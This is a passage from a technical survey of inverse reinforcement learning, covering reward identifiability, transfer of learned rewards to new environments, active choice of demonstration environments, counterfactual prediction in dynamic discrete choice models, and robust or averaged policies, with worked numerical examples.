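The learner in the last row nearly matched the demonstrator's performance in the source environment by treating the limits as dislikes, but it did worst of all once the limits were gone.

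### When the learner sets the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the observer choose the environments, whereas so far the observer has taken whatever was available. The demonstrator is optimal, not soft-optimal. Its reward in each task is the sum of a hidden part that is the same in every task, such as a driver's regard for pedestrians, and a known part specific to the task, such as a reward for parking the car.

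An optimal demonstrator in the two-button environment normally reveals only that A is at least as good as B. Adding a known bonus for being in B shows how much better A is. If the demonstrator still goes to A when the bonus is 0.5 but switches to B when it is 1.5, then A is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 more than B, and each further bonus can halve that range. Amin and colleagues do this for all states at once. In every state, one action stays put and another leads to a reference state where the reward is fixed at 0, so the demonstrator stays wherever the hidden reward plus the bonus is more than 0. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the bonuses are known, they also determine the scale of the reward.

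*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had earlier obtained a similar result by changing only the dynamics, though this leaves the reward's scale unknown. It distinguishes "representational" ambiguity, such as the choice of units, from "experimental" ambiguity, which a better experiment can remove.

If the learner can vary the bonuses but cannot redesign the environment, its accuracy depends on how much the available policies differ in how often they visit each state. In the two-button environment, every policy spends the same discounted time in Start and in End, so no bonus can reveal the rewards in those two states.

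Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and plans with the one at its centre. Each mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a cut through the centre, so the learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. No cut removes rewards within ε/2 of the true one, so the cuts must eventually stop. With m = n − 1 unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

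2m(m + 1) log(4√m/ε)

For four states and ε = 0.1, with values expressed as averages per step, the guarantee allows about 100 mistakes. The learner can meet it without finding the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, the learner can copy a single demonstration and stop making mistakes while knowing little about what the human wants.

### Testing the premises

The identification theorems assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. How much an error matters depends on how different the environments are. Suppose the second environment isn't the crossed wiring but one where each button leads to the wrong place 1% of the time. The log-odds for button 1 are then 0.9 and 0.882, and the observer has to infer D from the difference:

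D = (0.9 − 0.882)/0.018 = 1

An error of 0.02 in that difference, which corresponds to less than half a percentage point in how often the demonstrator presses the button, can make B look better than A. With crossed wires the divisor is 1.8, so the same error changes D by about 0.01. The rank is 5 in both cases, so checking the rank alone would not reveal how sensitive D is to errors. Cao and colleagues recommend also checking how close the equations are to losing rank. Rolland and colleagues give a margin that guarantees full rank even when the observer has only estimates of the dynamics.

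The bonus that makes the demonstrator's choices noisy must also keep the probability of every action above zero. Rolland and colleagues extend their result from the entropy bonus to any strongly convex alternative, but a counterexample from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that this is too broad. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. With one state and two actions, the demonstrator then always takes the better action if the rewards differ by 1 or more, so the size of the difference can't be recovered.

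Another premise is that the reward is the same in every environment. Suppose that in the crossed wiring, button 2 in Start is stiff, and pressing it reduces the demonstrator's reward by 1.5. The log-odds for button 1 there rise from −0.9 to 0.6. The two equations still have a solution, d = 0.75 and D = 0.17, so the observer sees no sign of a problem. If someone then repairs the button but leaves the wires crossed, an agent with this reward presses button 1 and ends up in B. If the button had been stiff in A as well, the demonstrator's behaviour there would have changed between the wirings. No single reward can explain that change, so the observer would have noticed.

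The most doubtful premise is that the demonstrator fully understands each environment. A demonstrator who hasn't noticed that the wires are crossed keeps pressing button 1 with probability 0.71. The equations then give d = 0.9 and D = 0, which is the reward for the button press. The true reward was among those that fit the data from one environment, but adding the second rules it out. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single demonstrator could supply all the data if its environment changes over time and it adapts, as investors do when markets change. Demonstrations made before it has adapted would mislead the observer in the same way.

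## Transfer error with a limited number of demonstrations

An observer with a finite record knows each demonstrator's policy only approximately. Many rewards then fit about equally well, and the practical question is how much regret the chosen reward can cause in a new environment. Metelli and co-authors began this line of work in 2021 by asking how much data it takes to estimate the whole feasible set of rewards for an optimal demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal demonstrators instead. They expect that similar guarantees without an entropy bonus would require either a smaller class of rewards or a special assumption about feasible sets, like one Metelli and co-authors made.

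### Full rank on almost no evidence

Two environments can meet the rank condition and still reveal almost nothing about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, here called Low and High, and two buttons. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 in High and 0 in Low. In the first environment, pressing either button in either state leads to Low with probability 0.75. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that pressing button 1 in Low leads to Low with probability 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

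Suppose β is 0.01 and T is 1. The buttons have no effect in the first environment, so the demonstrator presses each half the time. In the second, only the choice in Low matters, and there the demonstrator presses button 2 about 50.2% of the time. A demonstrator with the opposite reward, −1 in High, would press it 49.8% of the time. The observer needs about 50,000 recorded choices in Low to bring the standard error down to half the gap between these two rates. With much less data, the opposite reward fits about as well as the true one.

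The opposite reward does real damage in a target environment where High is permanent, button 2 leads there from Low, and button 1 stays in Low. An agent that plans with it stays in Low 96% of the time at each step. Its regret, including entropy bonuses, averages 4.81 over the two starting states. (The transition formula printed in the paper describes a different target, where the regret would be about 1.1, but the reported figure of 4.81 matches this one.)

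### The angle between two environments

The two-button environment shows the problem in two dimensions. As before, let d be the extra reward for pressing button 1 in Start, and D be how much more A is worth than B. With the original wiring, the rewards that fit lie on the line d + 0.9D = 0.9. With the wires crossed, they lie on the line d − 0.9D = −0.9. The lines cross at the true reward, d = 0 and D = 1, at an angle of 84°.

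Sampling error widens each line into a strip, and the learned reward can be anywhere in the overlap. If each strip extends a distance w on either side of its line and the lines cross at an angle θ, the farthest corner of the overlap is at a distance of

w / sin(θ/2)

from the true reward. For w = 0.01, this is 0.015 with the wires crossed. If the second environment is instead the one where each button leads to the wrong place 1% of the time, the lines cross at only 0.57° and the distance is 2.0, so D could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 2.5.

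A full reward function has more than two numbers, so each environment leaves a subspace of directions unidentified. Principal angles extend the comparison to these subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between an unidentified direction in one environment and an unidentified direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

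The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in either environment. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. For the original and crossed wirings, the first three angles are zero, corresponding to the three numbers the observer can still add freely to the reward.

Two environments can have very different transition probabilities and still be at an angle of zero. With β = 0, the two environments in the Low and High example have the same unidentified directions, although the chance of reaching Low drops from 75% to 25%. The drop is the same for every action in every state, so it gives no new information about what the demonstrator wants.

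### From the angle to a bound on regret

Suppose a learned reward makes both demonstrators nearly optimal, so that each would lose at most ε̂ by that reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that regret in any target environment is then at most

ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle between the source environments, and η and σ are positive constants. The proof has three steps:

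1. In each source environment, the learned reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one, apart from potential shaping.
2. By the argument with the two strips, the learned reward is within that distance divided by sin(θ₂/2) of the true one, apart from a constant.
3. Regret in the target is at most the square of this distance, divided by 2η.

Because the last step squares the distance, halving a small angle makes the bound about four times larger.

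The constants are so large that the bound is of little use as a numerical estimate. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(T(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1, T = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The factor grows as the demonstrator becomes less noisy, because the observer then sees too few mistakes to learn how much reward they lose. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and also analyse a bonus based on Tsallis entropy that avoids the exponential factor.

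One algorithm achieves a chosen ε̂ with high probability, using a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε̂². For two environments with two states and two actions each, the formula for this number gives about 16 million demonstrations per environment to reach ε̂ = 0.01 with 95% confidence. Halving the bound on regret takes four times as many demonstrations.

### One source and a nearby target

Skalse and Abate proved that no change of dynamics is small enough to guarantee transfer, but their proof allowed rewards of any size and rewards that depend on the next state. A second theorem from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows what happens if the reward depends only on the state and action and its size is limited. With demonstrations from a single source environment, regret in the target is at most

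(2/η) × max( 2ε̂/σ, M² sin²θ_max )

where M is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the brackets but not the second.

This angle stays small when the dynamics change only slightly. For example, in an environment with four states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives sin θ_max ≤ 0.18 when one percentage point of probability moves from one next state of a single action to another. So the source and target should be close together for a partly identified reward to transfer, even though two environments should be far apart to identify a reward for use anywhere.

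The paper's experiments test the first of these cases. An agent moves around a grid of 36 cells, and with some probability the wind pushes it one cell further. One demonstrator faces a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The researchers drew ten random rewards, recorded between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, and tested the learned rewards in a south wind and on a calm grid with the controls rotated.

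Stronger winds increased the second principal angle. They also reduced the error in the reward and the regret in the two targets, especially with the rotated controls. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on where the algorithm started. Even in this small world, the method needed a lot of data, partly because the reward has a separate value for each of 144 state-action pairs.

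### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

So far the source environments have been given. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose them from a fixed list, which makes sense when changing the environment is easier than recording another demonstration. For example, a robotics lab can easily change an object's friction or mass, but needs a skilled operator for every recording. Villin and colleagues assume a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known temperature, a task with a fixed number of steps, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

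Their method depends on how much information a demonstration gives about each possible change in the reward. In the two-button environment, if the demonstrator presses button 1 with probability p and a change in the reward shifts the log-odds by x, one demonstration gives p(1 − p)x² units of information about that change. With the original wiring, p(1 − p) is 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.21. Raising d by 1 shifts the log-odds by 1, so one demonstration gives about 0.21 units of information about d.

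Raising D by 1 while lowering d by 0.9 doesn't shift the log-odds, so demonstrations with the original wiring give no information about this combination. With the wires crossed, the same change shifts the log-odds by 1.8, and a single demonstration gives 0.67 units of information about the combination.

In general, this quantity is the curvature of both the demonstrator's optimal value and the fitting loss as the reward weights change. It is zero in the flat directions, along which no data from that environment can determine the weights. The directions perpendicular to all the flat ones form the environment's identifiable subspace, which the learner can calculate in advance using an agent that acts at random.

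The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner observes the demonstrator in each environment in turn, until the estimated reward is accurate enough to calculate curvatures.
2. In the active phase, the learner calculates the information gain of every environment on the list, observes the demonstrator in the one with the largest gain, and fits the reward again to all the data.

The gain is the ratio of the information another round would give to the information already collected, measured in the direction where this ratio is largest. After nine demonstrations with the original wiring and one with the wires crossed, the gain is 1/9 for the original wiring and 1 for the crossed wiring, so the learner chooses the crossed wiring next. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, regret in each listed environment is at most that environment's gain times a factor common to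 all of them. The learner therefore chooses the environment with the largest current bound on regret.

### Regret that more demonstrations can't reduce

For a target that isn't on the list, Villin and colleagues split the bound on regret into two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, after N demonstrations it is

d⋆ d_U / N + g⊥ B²

The first part falls as data accumulate. In it, d_U is the number of independent directions that the listed environments together identify, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects randomness in the transitions. The second part is a bias that doesn't depend on N. B is the maximum size of the reward weights, and g⊥ measures how sensitive behaviour in the target is to reward changes that none of the listed environments can reveal.

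The shortcut to End illustrates the bias. If the list contains only the original and crossed wirings, no number of demonstrations can rule out the reward of −4 in A and −5 in B, which fails with this shortcut. Clever selection doesn't help because neither environment provides the missing information, so the learner has to add a different environment to the list.

The first part of the bound falls as 1/N, faster than the 1/√N of the 2024 bound. Villin and colleagues build on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the 1/N rate for a single environment and show that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on it when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. The faster rate is possible because the fitting loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. Sampling noise shifts the estimated weights in proportion to 1/√N,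 and the resulting loss grows with the square of that error. A hundred times more data therefore reduces this part of the bound by a factor of about 100 rather than 10.

The number of environments affects how long the warm-up takes but not the rate afterwards. If a learner instead keeps cycling through the environments, its guarantee gets worse as their number grows, because it may use most of its demonstrations on environments that provide no new information.

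### Tests on random environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had a list of ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations. They measured each learner's worst regret over 1,000 new environments and averaged the results over 20 runs. The lists were either "uniform", with all pairs of environments differing by similar amounts, or "arbitrary", with some environments much more unusual than others.

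| Method | Regret × 100, uniform list | Regret × 100, arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and co-authors) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
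| Robust imitation across environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment (GAIL) | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Choosing environments actively helped most on the arbitrary lists, where it cut regret by about a third compared with taking the environments in turn. The learner concentrated on environments that resembled many others and on the most isolated one.

On both kinds of list, a reward learned in one fixed environment led to more regret in new environments than copying the demonstrator's policy, which counts against the original argument for learning rewards. An agent that plans with a wrong reward may pursue the wrong goal competently, while a copied policy keeps some of the demonstrator's randomness. Learning a reward was clearly better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Even then, taking the environments in turn did only slightly better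 than behavioural cloning on the arbitrary lists.

The second principal angle between pairs of environments did not predict these results. It averaged 0.57 radians on the arbitrary lists and 0.03 on the uniform ones, yet regret was lower on the uniform lists. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound for two environments. Ten environments together may reveal directions that no two of them reveal well.

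The proof requires a warm-up, but using a third of the demonstrations for it raised regret on the listed environments by about 15% compared with no warm-up.

### Why an unsolvable maze is informative

In a second test, the learner chose among 100 mazes of 49 cells. All the mazes had the same three goals, where the demonstrator earned a reward for waiting. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. With a warm-up, active choice caught up after about 60.

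About a third of the mazes the learner chose had no route to any goal. These mazes can be useful because, when walls cut off every goal but the rest of the maze is open, the demonstrator wanders at random. This shows the observer that none of the cells the demonstrator can reach is better than another, which rules out many false rewards at once. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator heads for a goal and waits there, which shows little about the other cells. A choice is also most sensitive to small changes in reward when behaviour is random, since p(1 − p) is largest when the choice probability p is one half.

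The learner needed to see some demonstrations before it could choose mazes well. It did worse when it picked the whole sequence of mazes in advance than when it picked them one at a time, although a similar approach had worked fairly well on the random environments.

The closest earlier method is the environment design approach of Buening et al. (2024). Villin et al. describe it as searching for environments where the current reward is likely to perform worst, with no guarantee on the number of demonstrations. It also requires much more computation. With 100 mazes, choosing one at round 50 means solving on the order of 5,000 planning problems, whereas the curvature method reuses policies it has already computed. In the maze tests, actively choosing mazes by curvature led to lower regret with lists of 5, 20 and 100 mazes.

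### Fitting the source and target together

These methods all learn a reward and then plan with it in the target. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that working in two stages adds an avoidable error. They assume that the observer has demonstrations from the source and a record of transitions, without rewards, from the target. They also fix the reward of an anchor action, which selects one reward from the feasible set in advance, so their results concern sampling error rather than ambiguity.

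A one-number example shows where the error comes from. Suppose fitting the source means solving q = 1 + 0.5q, which gives q = 2, and the agent receives q as its reward at every step in the target. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value in the target is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If the fitting stops early at q = 1.9, planning gives a value of 19 instead of 20.

The source equation still contains the information needed to correct this error. At q = 1.9, its right side is 1.95, which is 0.05 more than q. Dividing this gap by 1 − 0.5 gives 0.1, the amount missing from q, and adding this to q restores the value of 20. A two-stage method discards the gap when it moves on to the target.

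Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations as one problem and prove that near the solution this has the same effect as adding the correction. A small leftover error in the source fit then has no first-order effect on the target values. Errors in the estimated source dynamics still affect the result. If the observer estimates the 0.5 in the example as 0.4, the corrected answer is 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 instead of 2.

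They tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The table gives the results for 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a target temperature of 0.05.

| Measure | Two stages | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the target's action-values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
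| Squared error in the target's state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The joint fit made the state values far more accurate but reduced regret by only about 2%. At higher temperatures, regret fell by 1% to 4%. The decisions probably changed so little because a large error in a state's value does little harm if it affects all the good actions alike.

A variant that starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction to it also had a regret of 0.168, but the squared error in its reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage method. This is another reason not to judge a learned reward by its distance from the true reward.

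Hao and colleagues caution that the joint fit is not guaranteed to do better with every finite sample, because it solves a larger problem and so has more sampling error. It also loses part of the appeal of learning rewards, because the learner needs data from the target while fitting the reward and has to repeat the fit for each new target.

### Simulated demonstrators and wrong models

The largest of these tests has 128 states, and a computer generated the demonstrations in all of them from a known reward and the assumed choice rule. Villin and colleagues suggest extending their method to neural networks by calculating the curvature only for the last layer, but they haven't tested this.

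Human demonstrators will not follow the assumed rule exactly. For two source environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound accounts for this by adding four times the demonstrators' deviation from optimal behaviour to ε̂. It then divides the sum by sin²(θ₂/2), so the sum doubles if θ₂ is 90° and grows by a factor of about 130 if θ₂ is 10°. Similar source environments therefore magnify both sampling noise and errors in the demonstrator model, and more demonstrations reduce only the sampling noise.

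Villin and colleagues avoid this multiplier by assuming that the demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal for some reward close to the true one, and that this reward is the same in every environment. The bound then grows only by a constant times the demonstrator's regret. A demonstrator that is slightly wrong about the goal, or whose temperature differs slightly from the assumed one, can meet this condition, but one that hasn't noticed that the wires are crossed does not, because its behaviour fits the reward for the button press, which is far from the true reward.

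## Predicting behaviour when the reward stays unidentified

An observer who can't watch the demonstrator anywhere else can't narrow down the rewards that fit the demonstrations, but those rewards may still lead to the same prediction. Suppose a penalty of 0.5 will be added for pressing button 1 in Start. Whether the demonstrator cares about being in A or likes the button press itself, the log-odds of pressing button 1 fall from 0.9 to 0.4, so it presses the button 60% of the time instead of 71%. Every other reward that fits the demonstrations also gives 60%, so the observer can predict the effect of the penalty without knowing the reward.

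Economists call a prediction about a changed situation a counterfactual, and it is identified if all the rewards that fit the data give the same prediction. The idea comes from dynamic discrete choice models, where economists face the same inverse problem with people and firms as the demonstrators. Rust (1987) inferred the costs behind decisions to replace the engines of ageing buses. Hotz and Miller (1993) showed that the differences between the values of actions can be recovered from choice probabilities. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that the rewards behind those values are not identified, because one number per state remains free. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which counterfactuals are still identified.

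### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists often pick one reward from the feasible set by choosing an anchor action and setting its reward to zero in every state. A rule for picking one reward is called a normalisation. Hao and colleagues list others, such as making the rewards in each state add up to zero.

With button 1 as the anchor, the only reward left in the two-button environment is the −0.9 for pressing button 2 in Start. The table shows how often a soft-optimal demonstrator with T = 1 would press button 1 in Start after various changes, under this reward and under the true one.

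| Change | True reward | Button 1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| Charge of 0.5 for button 1 in Start | 60% | 60% |
| All rewards doubled | 86% | 86% |
| Only the rewards in A doubled | 86% | 71% |
| Wires crossed | 29% | 71% |

Only the last two of the five rows depend on the normalisation. Doubling the rewards in A doesn't affect an agent whose rewards there are assumed to be zero.

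Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. When all rewards are doubled, the true and normalised rewards give the same predicted behaviour (86%). But the demonstrator's value in Start, including the entropy bonus, rises by 0.71 under the true reward and falls by 0.19 under the normalised one, which contains only a penalty. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if the change instead adds fixed amounts to the rewards, the observer can predict its effect on both behaviour and welfare.

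### Changes to rewards and changes to dynamics

Potential shaping explains the pattern. Any two state-action rewards that fit the demonstrations differ only by a shaping term, and a prediction is identified if their difference is still a shaping term after the change. A charge of 0.5 changes both rewards by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. Doubling every reward doubles the potential, so the difference is still a shaping term. Doubling only the rewards in A doubles only part of the shaping term, so the additions no longer cancel along a path.

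Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change that are linear in the original rewards have identified effects whatever the dynamics: adding amounts set without knowing the reward, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding one constant to every reward. The effect of a 1,000-dollar subsidy on a firm's entry into a market is therefore identified, but the effect of a 10% cut in its entry cost usually isn't, because the observer doesn't know the entry cost. The same problem arises with Rust's buses when predicting the effect of making engine replacement 10% more expensive.

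An observer can predict behaviour after an action is removed, provided that the states and the effects of the other actions stay the same. Behaviour after an action is added can be predicted only if the new action's rewards are a suitable weighted average of existing ones and its transitions match. An observer can predict what one group would do with another group's rewards if both face the same dynamics, but not if only the rewards for some actions are swapped.

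For changes in the dynamics, the condition is stricter. Choose any action J as a reference, and write R_J and R_a for the lists of rewards for actions J and a in each state. All the rewards that fit satisfy

R_a = M_a R_J + known terms, where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

The matrix M_a gives the change in the rewards for action a that offsets a change in the rewards for J. If only the dynamics change, the new behaviour is identified if and only if every M_a stays the same. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, first proved versions of this in 2014. The condition holds if actions never affect the next state, before or after the change, because M_a is then the identity matrix. It fails for most changes that matter for transferring a reward. All these results assume that the discount factor is known.

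Assumptions about the form of the reward can make behaviour predictable even when the data don't fully identify the reward. Suppose a firm's reward is a fixed cost, which depends on its action and on things it controls, plus an unknown weight times a measured return that varies with market prices. With enough variation in returns, the data identify the weight but not the fixed costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data also identify the effect of a change in how prices move, and that most published predictions about changed dynamics are of this kind. Identification is not guaranteed if the assumed form is wrong.

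### Farmland and fertiliser

Kalouptsidi and colleagues used data on American farmland to test the effect of a normalisation. Each year an owner either plants crops or leaves the field for another use, and the cost of planting depends on how long the field has been out of crops. They estimated a model of this choice twice. The first version follows an earlier study by Scott and sets the fixed cost of not planting to zero. The second drops this assumption and uses the resale price of land to measure the field's value to its owner.

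| | Not planting set to zero | Resale prices used |
|---|---|---|
| Planting straight after crops, dollars per acre | −722 | −1,229 |
| Planting after one year without crops, dollars per acre | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Long-run elasticity of cropland | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Effect of a fertiliser tax on cropland | +32% | −16% |

The elasticity measures how much cropland responds to a lasting rise in crop returns. A 10% rise in returns increases cropland by a little under 6% in both versions. The versions agree because the data identify the weight on returns.

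The fertiliser tax changes the fixed costs, which the data don't identify. A year's rest lets the soil recover and saves fertiliser, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues represent the tax by raising the cost of replanting by a tenth of the estimated benefit of that rest. With resale prices, the benefit averages 110 dollars per acre and the tax 11. With the normalisation, the estimated benefit is −1,862 dollars, so the tax turns into a subsidy of 186 dollars and cropland expands. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but its description and results match this version.)

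The resale figures are inconsistent with the assumption that leaving land unplanted has no fixed cost. But using them requires assuming that land sells for what it is worth to its owner, so −16% is a better-founded prediction, not a measured effect.

### Bounds instead of a single prediction

When a prediction isn't identified, the observer can still report its range over all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that this range is an interval when the outcome is a single number, such as an average effect on welfare, and they give methods for calculating its end points.

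Suppose the observer of the two-button environment knows from elsewhere that D, the amount by which A is worth more than B, is between 0 and 2. The demonstrations then fix the extra reward for pressing button 1 in Start at 0.9 − 0.9D. With the wires crossed, the log-odds of pressing button 1 are 0.9 − 1.8D, which is between −2.7 and 0.9. The demonstrator will therefore press button 1 with probability between 6% and 71%.

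Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive similar bounds for the reverse problem, in which the observer can measure what the agent is maximising but doesn't know its model of the world. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and someone then fixes the patients' blood pressure with another drug. From the system's past behaviour, the observer can infer only that its estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In other cases the bounds rule out an action, which is useful if that action is dangerous.

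### Choosing for the worst case

An agent in the new environment has to act even if the bounds are wide. Most algorithms plan with whichever fitting reward the optimiser happens to find, as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

minimise over policies π: the maximum over fitting rewards R of [ best return under R − return of π under R ]

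They call the resulting regret the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It is zero if one policy is optimal for every reward that fits the data. Otherwise, it measures how much return could be lost because of the remaining ambiguity.

Suppose the wires are crossed and the agent presses button 1 with probability p. If D = 0, pressing button 2 loses 0.9, so the expected regret is 0.9(1 − p). If D = 2, pressing button 1 loses 2.7, so the expected regret is 2.7p. The worst-case expected regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 0.25, where the agent loses at most 0.675 on average. An agent that planned with an arbitrary reward consistent with the demonstrations could lose 2.7.

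The criterion also separates serious ambiguity from trivial ambiguity. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, one candidate reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, while the other gives 1 − Δ and 1. The best action differs between the two rewards, so a strict test of identification fails. But if Δ is 0.1, always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest tossing a coin between the two actions, which minimises the worst-case loss only when Δ = 1. For Δ = 0.1, the coin toss could lose 0.5, and the best mixture takes the first action about 91% of the time.

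Finding the robust policy is generally hard to compute. The algorithm they provide, Rob-ReL, solves a simpler problem, which is to estimate how much better one given policy is than another. It can combine demonstrations with judgements about which of two trajectories or policies is better:

1. Estimate from data how often each policy visits each state-action pair, and the dynamics of the environments where the demonstrations took place.
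2. Find the fitting reward that makes the difference between the two policies' returns smallest, and the one that makes it largest.
3. Report the midpoint of these two differences, with half the distance between them as the largest possible error.

Step 2 alternates between improving the reward and raising the penalties on any evidence the reward violates. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the reported value and its error bound are accurate to within ε with high probability, using an amount of data that grows as 1/ε². The proof requires that some reward satisfy all the evidence by a margin. No reward can make a policy better than optimal, so the observer cannot assume that a demonstrator is exactly optimal and has to allow some suboptimality.

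In the Rob-ReL experiment, a simulated person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The algorithm used six pieces of evidence about her preferences to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. Rewards consistent with this evidence gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, half the 1.64 possible when choosing an arbitrary consistent reward. The true difference was 0.39. Because the range of possible differences includes zero, the evidence doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers.

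### Averaging over the rewards that fit

The other option is to minimise average regret, which requires a weight for each reward that fits the demonstrations. In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli show that this is much easier to compute. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over these rewards equals its return under their average. The agent can calculate that average, or centroid, and plan once with it.

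The predicted behaviour then depends on how the reward functions are weighted. Giving equal weight to every reward function with entries between −1 and 1 still favours some policies over others. Suppose an agent in one state can stay there or leave for a second state, where it remains forever and chooses between two actions. If the rewards for all four actions are drawn at random from −1 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying is optimal only 35% of the time, because an agent that leaves can choose the better of two rewards.

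Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by putting the limits on values and advantages instead of rewards. In their set, each state's value ranges evenly on both sides of zero, so the shaping term in the fitting rewards averages out and only the advantages remain. Up to harmless rescaling, the centroids are:

- for an optimal demonstrator, 1 for the action it takes in a state it visits and 0 for the other actions there;
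- for a soft-optimal demonstrator, log π(a | s);
- for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in that state.

All three are easy to estimate by counting actions, without knowing the dynamics. But the second is the myopic reward. Fu and colleagues had already found that it can fail in new environments, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge. With the wires crossed, an agent that plans with the myopic reward presses button 1, ends up in B and loses 0.9.

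Their simulations show the same tendency. On a grid of 100 cells, they reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The agent tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the cells the demonstrator had visited. It can also plan a route to a cell where it can repeat a rewarded action, so it does more than copy. The simulations show how the method generalises, but they compare patterns of behaviour and don't measure how much true reward the agent earns.

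### Where caution and averaging disagree

If A is worth between 0 and 2 more than B, the cautious agent presses button 2 three times in four when the wires are crossed. An agent that gives equal weight to every value of D in this range presses it every time, because D averages 1, which makes button 2 worth 0.9 more on average. This agent has lower average regret than the cautious agent, but its worst-case regret is higher, at 0.9 rather than 0.675.

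Different weights can reverse its choice. If D is 0 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, the average advantage of button 1 is

0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 2.7 = 0.18

The averaging agent now presses button 1 every time and risks losing 2.7, while the cautious agent still mostly presses button 2. The weights behind the centroid also favour button 1. Under these weights, A and B are equally valuable on average, so the button accounts for the demonstrator's whole preference.

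Caution works without weights, but the rewards must have limits on their size, because otherwise the worst-case regret is usually infinite for every policy. The limits also affect which policy the cautious agent chooses. If D can't exceed 1, for example, it presses each button half the time. Averaging suits an observer who has real evidence about which rewards are likely, while caution suits one who knows only how large they can be. The centroid assumes neither kind of knowledge, and its weights are a mathematical convenience, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge. They also note that weights which treat all policies equally in the source environment might not do so in the target.

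### Measuring the ambiguity in a language model's reward

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply the weighted approach to language models. They trained a model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs. For each prompt, they paired an output from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's output as preferred. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of text features, and the log-odds of a preference are proportional to the difference in reward between the two outputs.

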